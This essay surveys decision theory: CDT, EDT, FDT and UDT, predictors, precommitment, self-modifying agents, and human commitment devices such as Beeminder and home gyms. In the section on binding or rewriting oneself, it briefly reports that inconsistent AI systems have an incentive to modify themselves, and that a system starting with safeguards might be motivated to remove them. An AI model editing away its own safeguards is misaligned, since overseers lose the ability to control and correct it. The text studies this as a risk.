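### Predictors that don't run a copy

Taylor's treatment of Newcomb-like problems requires the predictor to simulate the agent exactly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far the approach extends beyond exact simulation.

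The first example is a Newcomb predictor that is only 75% accurate. It behaves as if it tossed a coin, filled the opaque box at random on heads, and simulated the agent on tails. The agent might then be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails, and SIA assigns each possibility a probability of 1/3. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains $1,000,000 if the agent is simulated and loses $1,000 if it is real. The expected gain is about $332,667, so the CDT agent takes one box.

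In a harder example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does. Theodora chooses twice, without remembering her first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she herself cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3.$$

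The formula is exactly what would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Although no one is actually simulated, Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and assign a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. CDT then permits three policies, which are never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best available and the 36% policy is the worst, so CDT again permits the best policy but doesn't favor it over the others.

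Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for cases where the other party's behavior varies smoothly with the agent's policy. The agent weights the possibility of being each party by how often that party acts and how strongly that party's behavior responds to a small change in the agent's policy. With those beliefs, a CDT agent can follow any *ex ante* optimal policy without wanting to deviate.

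The method fails when a small change in policy can make behavior jump. For example, a predictor might fill the box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 50%, so a tiny change in policy at that threshold can determine whether the box is filled. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with such a jump, CDT can't support the best policy under any reasonable beliefs. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent takes seriously the possibility that it is any exact copy of itself that might exist, and doesn't believe it is somewhere it could never be.

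One could object that they choose the agent's beliefs to get the answer they want. An agent whose predictor read its DNA at birth has no obvious reason to suspect it is in a simulation. They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does. They also require its beliefs to be independent of its utilities, so it can't adjust them to justify an act it likes. Even so, the weights come from how other parties' behavior varies with the agent's policy, whether or not the agent causes that variation. CDT normally excludes this kind of dependence, but here it enters through the agent's beliefs about where it is.

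### Agents that know their own source code

Taylor says it isn't clear how to extend her theorem to agents that lack a clean boundary with their environment, such as an agent that simulates its predictor. Such an agent can work out the prediction by thinking, but agents in her model learn only from observations. The proof also compares policies by swapping one for another while keeping the environment the same, and an agent that knows its own code can't do this without contradiction.

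One of Taylor's answers to that problem was policy-dependent source code, but a commenter under *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* worried that it could lead an agent to choose the worse option. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine being a program that goes right despite that experience. Such programs might mostly exist in unusual worlds where going right pays $100, so the agent could end up going right. Taylor agreed that this was a problem, but thought it even stranger to imagine that a program built to maximize payoff goes right.

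Her other answer was counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An agent that is still deciding doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what would follow from each act. Once it has acted, only one course of events remains. Taylor's main complaint was that different agents know different things, which makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well.

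In 2020 she made this view more precise with a model of an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If a formal reasoner could prove beforehand that it will take the $5, then any statement beginning "if I take the $10" would be trivially true, including "if I take the $10, I get nothing". It might take the $5 for that reason.

Taylor's model uses linear logic, in which applying a premise uses it up, like putting a dollar in a vending machine. The agent has one "start" and two rules, which turn "start" into either $5 or $10, so it can use either rule but not both. A further rule lets it conclude what its program outputs, but only after it has taken a bill. Both options therefore stay open while it deliberates, and it takes the $10. One reader couldn't see what linear logic added, since known methods already handle the trivially true statements. Taylor answered that her approach needs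 no infinite search for proofs and handles multi-step decisions more neatly.

Working on the model made her less worried about nonrealism and more worried about policy-dependent source code, which requires a collection of deterministic universes instead of one. Asked later, she said she still endorsed the linear-logic model. Her return to nonrealism has a drawback, however. She had written that nonrealism leads most naturally to timeless decision theory, which is dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging. Avoiding that inconsistency was one of her original reasons for preferring policy-dependent source code.

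## Should an agent bind itself, rewrite itself or simply follow the best policy?

An agent that expects its later self to make the wrong choice can bind that self in advance or, if it is a program, rewrite it. According to LessWrong's entry on UDT, dynamically inconsistent AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves, which is inherently risky. Rewriting is also a limited fix, because the agent uses its old decision theory to choose the new one.

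### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a CDT agent that will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, and each copy can also rewrite itself afterwards.

Before the copying, the agent can cause both players to cooperate, because the copy will inherit any change it makes to itself. Rewriting itself is worth 2 and staying the same is worth 1, so it rewrites itself. If it misses that chance, neither copy will rewrite itself when given a second chance after the copying, because each regards the other's behavior as outside its influence. Both therefore defect, as CDT agents do in any prisoner's dilemma.

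More generally, a CDT agent that edits itself at time $t$ becomes an agent that always does what would have been best given what it could still influence at $t$. Writers on LessWrong call this successor Son-of-CDT. It does well when others predict its behavior after the edit, but it responds to predictions made before the edit just as CDT does.

The value of a commitment therefore depends on when the agent can make it. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega scans the agent, uses the scan to predict whether it will pay, and then tosses the coin. With the same $100 and $10,000 as before, a commitment to pay has these expected values:

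| When the agent can commit | Judged by CDT | Judged by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| After the scan, before the coin lands | −$50 | $4,950 |
| After seeing tails | −$100 | −$100 |

Once Omega has the scan, the CDT agent expects nothing from committing except a 50% chance of losing $100. The EDT agent still treats its commitment as evidence about Omega's prediction, so it would commit at any time before it sees tails.

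EDT agents also have problems that CDT agents avoid. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an AI system that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will refuse. The researcher explains all of this in the request.

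If the system follows EDT, it pays, because paying would mean there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing would mean there is one and it loses $150 million. But its payment can't prevent a scandal. A system that pays loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Before the request arrives, an EDT agent would therefore pay up to $99.6 million to become an agent that refuses. A CDT agent already refuses.

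A CDT agent is vulnerable to a different kind of blackmail, and it won't rewrite itself to avoid this kind even when it can. A researcher has the agent's original source code and can deploy a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher will deploy the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse.

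The researcher would leave such an agent alone, but makes the prediction from the original code, which the agent can no longer affect. If the agent thinks the chance of an attack is $q$, refusing costs it $150q$ million in expectation and paying costs $100q$ million. So it stays willing to pay, the researcher foresees this, and the attack goes ahead. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the edit. An earlier edit wouldn't help either, as long as the researcher uses the original code to make the prediction.

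The LessWrong essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* argues that people hardly need to worry about this, because nobody has predicted them in enough detail for it to matter. Programs are more exposed, because anyone who keeps a copy of a program's original code could use it to make such a prediction years later.

### Acting as though already committed

An agent could skip the rewriting and simply do what it would have committed to do. Soares and Fallenstein's argument for choosing in this way is that an agent that updates on what it sees and then picks the best act is also following a policy. Call that policy $\pi_u$. An agent that compares all policies could choose $\pi_u$ too, so it can't do worse by its own prior:

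$$\max_{\pi} V_0(\pi)\;\ge\; V_0(\pi_u)$$

Here $V_0(\pi)$ is the *ex ante* value of policy $\pi$. The two sides are equal in ordinary problems, but the left side is larger in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) add the practical objection that, to precommit, an agent has to foresee the problem, make a plan, and often spend resources on binding itself. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that a predictor may also be computing. When the agent imagines a different output, it imagines the prediction changing to match.

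FDT also solves the stolen source code problem, which policy selection alone does not. A CDT agent that compares whole policies still treats the researcher's prediction as independent of the policy it picks. An FDT agent reasons that its original code would reach the same conclusion about refusing as it is reaching now. It decides to refuse, and the researcher foresees this and never deploys the virus. The drawback is that the agent must reason about a function having an output it doesn't have, which is the contradiction Taylor tried to avoid with policy-dependent source code.

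Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a correct decision theory should recommend its own use. CDT fails this test because it recommends that agents stop using it for future problems but keep using it for any already under way. They report that CDT defenders Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that being irrational is sometimes better. On that view, an agent that rewrites itself doesn't show that CDT was mistaken, because the rewriting is an act with good effects, even though it will lead the agent to choose irrationally later.

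A defender of CDT can add that any theory does badly if someone sets out to punish it. A predictor could reward only people who always choose the alphabetically first option, and nobody would conclude that this is a sensible way to decide. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes an agent will take, not to how it decides. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do once it can see that the box is full, since by then it has already received the benefit of being predictable.

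Whether an agent would want to rewrite itself also matters to people who build AI systems. Demski's *Understanding Trust* uses several versions of UDT to study which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself. He is concerned that a system that starts out with safeguards might be motivated to remove them.

### Which prior should judge the policy?

The inequality above compares policies using the agent's prior beliefs. In ordinary problems, a poor prior often does little harm, because the best act after an observation doesn't depend on how likely that observation seemed beforehand. But when a predictor links the agent's behavior after one observation to its payoff after another, what the agent should do depends on how likely each observation seemed beforehand.

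In counterfactual mugging, if the prior probability of heads is $h$, a policy of paying is worth

$$10{,}000h-100(1-h),$$

which is positive only when $h$ is above about 1%. Suppose one agent's prior puts heads at 50% and another's puts it at 0.5%. After both have seen the coin land tails, they agree about how it landed, but the first pays and the second refuses. Neither can appeal to what it has seen, because both are using beliefs from before they saw it.

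It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. It could use its beliefs from a minute before the coin toss, or the ones it had when someone first switched it on. In a February 2026 essay, Demski says that needing a prior is a minor problem if an agent comes with one built in, as many idealized Bayesian agents do. The problem is greater if the agent later acquires new concepts, because its original prior may assign no probabilities to statements that use them. He suggests that such an agent might keep a prior separate from its current beliefs and let both change.

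Readers of the commitment-theory essay discussed a more extreme case, in which an agent sets aside nearly everything it has learned. One suggested that the agent would lose its reasons for thinking its own values are common in the universe, so it might give more weight to other values when cooperating with distant agents. The essay's author answered that the agent would also have to set aside what physicists have told it about the size of the universe, and would then have no reason to believe those distant agents exist. Ignoring some of this evidence while keeping the rest needs a justification that the instruction to use one's prior doesn't provide.

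### When people bind themselves

Schwarz points out that a later self who is bound carries out the plan instead of deciding based on its own information and goals. This can hurt the people in Taylor's post on "self-blackmail", who make resolutions before they know how busy they will be.

Suppose a workout is worth 3 to someone in a normal week and −6 in a busy one, and 30% of weeks are busy. A commitment to exercise every week is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 6 = 0.3 a week. Someone who makes no commitment and skips every busy week, plus half the normal ones out of laziness, gets 0.7 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.05. A commitment to exercise except in busy weeks would be worth 2.1, so the problem is the rule's rigidity, not planning ahead. But it is hard to define "busy" in advance, and a tired person is tempted to interpret the definition generously.

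Taylor is also concerned about how feeling bound affects a person's thinking. A student who believes they ought to finish a graduate program may treat every doubt about it as a failure of willpower and never examine whether the doubt is justified. Taylor has often joined projects with enthusiasm, become unmotivated and quit, losing time and money. At the time she struggled to explain why she shouldn't continue, but a year later she could usually find good reasons. This is modest evidence that her doubts were justified, since people are good at finding reasons for what they have already done.

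Ziz's file of promises produced a conflict of this kind. She said it divided her into a commander who made the hard decisions and a subordinate who did the work and suffered for it. The arrangement failed when she demanded too much of it on too tight a deadline.

Beeminder, a service that lets people stake money on meeting their goals, is more forgiving because users can pay to start again after a failure. Ziz objected that its users practice giving in to blackmail instead of learning to work out what they want. Taylor's doubts about ambitious promises extend to Beeminder.

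Taylor contrasts her "commitment-by-bet", such as buying a home gym, with artificial penalties, such as giving your belongings to a friend who returns them only if you exercise. If a $1,000 home gym is worth $1,800 to someone who uses it all year and nothing to someone who doesn't, it is worth buying only if the chance of using it all year is above 56%. A gym membership may be a better bet.

Buying the gym can also change the odds, which complicates the calculation. Someone who owns one may start to think of themselves as a person who exercises. Taylor warns against buying things to create that effect, and one of her readers described people who buy a year's membership, feel as pleased as if they had already exercised, and then rarely go.

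Two people can also make such a bet together. A couple who hope to stay together might take out a joint mortgage instead of exchanging promises. If they separated, the cost would be mostly financial. Taylor notes that people who always keep their explicit promises to each other earn more trust, which is a reason to make few of them.

### Does each moment choose for itself?

A home gym influences the later self by making exercise easier, but leaves it free to decide. That fits DiGiovanni's view that a person's earlier and later selves are separate decision-makers. He accepts that the earlier self can set up real constraints and can turn down a deal because it foresees what the later self will do. But he says that merely intending to leave the small box in transparent Newcomb doesn't oblige the later self to leave it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

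DiGiovanni agrees that the later self has the same values and so also wants the big box to be full. He doesn't think this is a reason to leave the small box, because the later self has already looked and nothing it does now can make the money more likely to be there. He also rejects the suggestion that it should think of itself as choosing a policy. Leaving the small box is the best policy only according to beliefs the agent no longer holds, so arguing from the value of that policy assumes what he disputes.

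The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different difficulty. In the desert, Parfit's hitchhiker would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his arm if he later failed to pay, and Carlsmith asks why the hitchhiker shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the hitchhiker's mother, who values his life as much as he does, finds him safe in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She is delighted that her son is alive, but she has no reason to burn the money.

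This analogy omits the reason people want the hitchhiker to pay, which is that the driver rescued him because she expected him to. Nothing in the story suggests that she considered his mother. If she had rescued him only because she foresaw that his mother would burn the $5, it would be much less obvious that the mother should refuse. DiGiovanni could still say that the mother would lose nothing by refusing, but the example would no longer make this seem like common sense.

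The essay on commitment theory offers a reply that accepts much of what DiGiovanni says. It proposes that people commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. They would then act as FDT recommends, out of loyalty to their past selves, but could admit that following through is sometimes irrational.

The essay tests this on a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe must open one of two boxes. The right one will cover their home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left one is empty unless Omega predicted that they would choose the right one, in which case it holds a bomb that will burn them to death. Omega is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The person can see the bomb.

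Beforehand, committing to the left box carries a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, while committing to the right box almost guarantees hours of cleaning. People take much larger risks to save time when they drive to work, so a typical person would commit to the left box. If they then saw the bomb, they would have to keep the commitment and die. The essay compares this to deciding at night to get up early, but concedes that whether anyone could go through with it is an empirical question.

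DiGiovanni would doubt that they could. He thinks everyday resolutions work because something in the moment supports them, such as the guilt of betraying a friend's secret, and he can't imagine a similar feeling about leaving money in a box. He agrees that persuading yourself to follow the best policy might be sensible beforehand. But this doesn't support UDT in cases where nobody could ever have made the commitment. For example, UDT may require an agent to act as if it didn't yet know some fact of mathematics, even if the agent was never uncertain about it.

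Wei Dai objected to the essay for the opposite reason. He didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational before anyone had ruled out a theory that would let them simply do what is rational. The essay's author replied that the framing was meant for conversations with skeptics and doesn't ultimately work. Another reader wondered whether they had just committed themselves to demanding $9 out of every $10 in bargaining games. That might have been a good commitment, but two people who have both made it can't reach a deal.

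In a 2026 essay, Demski challenges DiGiovanni's picture of what an agent is. He thinks an agent's decisions, like the parts of an animal, mostly work toward shared purposes. Good advice to an agent shouldn't set those decisions against one another. One test he considers is whether a different way of deciding would be better from the standpoint of every decision the agent faces.

This works well for the agent that wakes in a red room and a blue room and gets the most if it presses the button in both. If it never presses, it would prefer in either room to be an agent that presses in both. There is no such agreement in transparent Newcomb, because an agent that sees a full box does better by taking the small box too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns. The selves of DiGiovanni's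 agent share most of their values and differ mainly in what they know, so the agent isn't fragmented in that way.

Demski allows for both kinds of agent by treating some facts as relevant to what the agent cares about. An agent that values money equally however the coin lands should pay Omega after seeing tails. An agent that wants money only in the world that turns out to be real may refuse, and its earlier and later decisions needn't conflict. He hasn't fully worked out this proposal, but it would let an agent be consistent without always following the policy that looked best beforehand.
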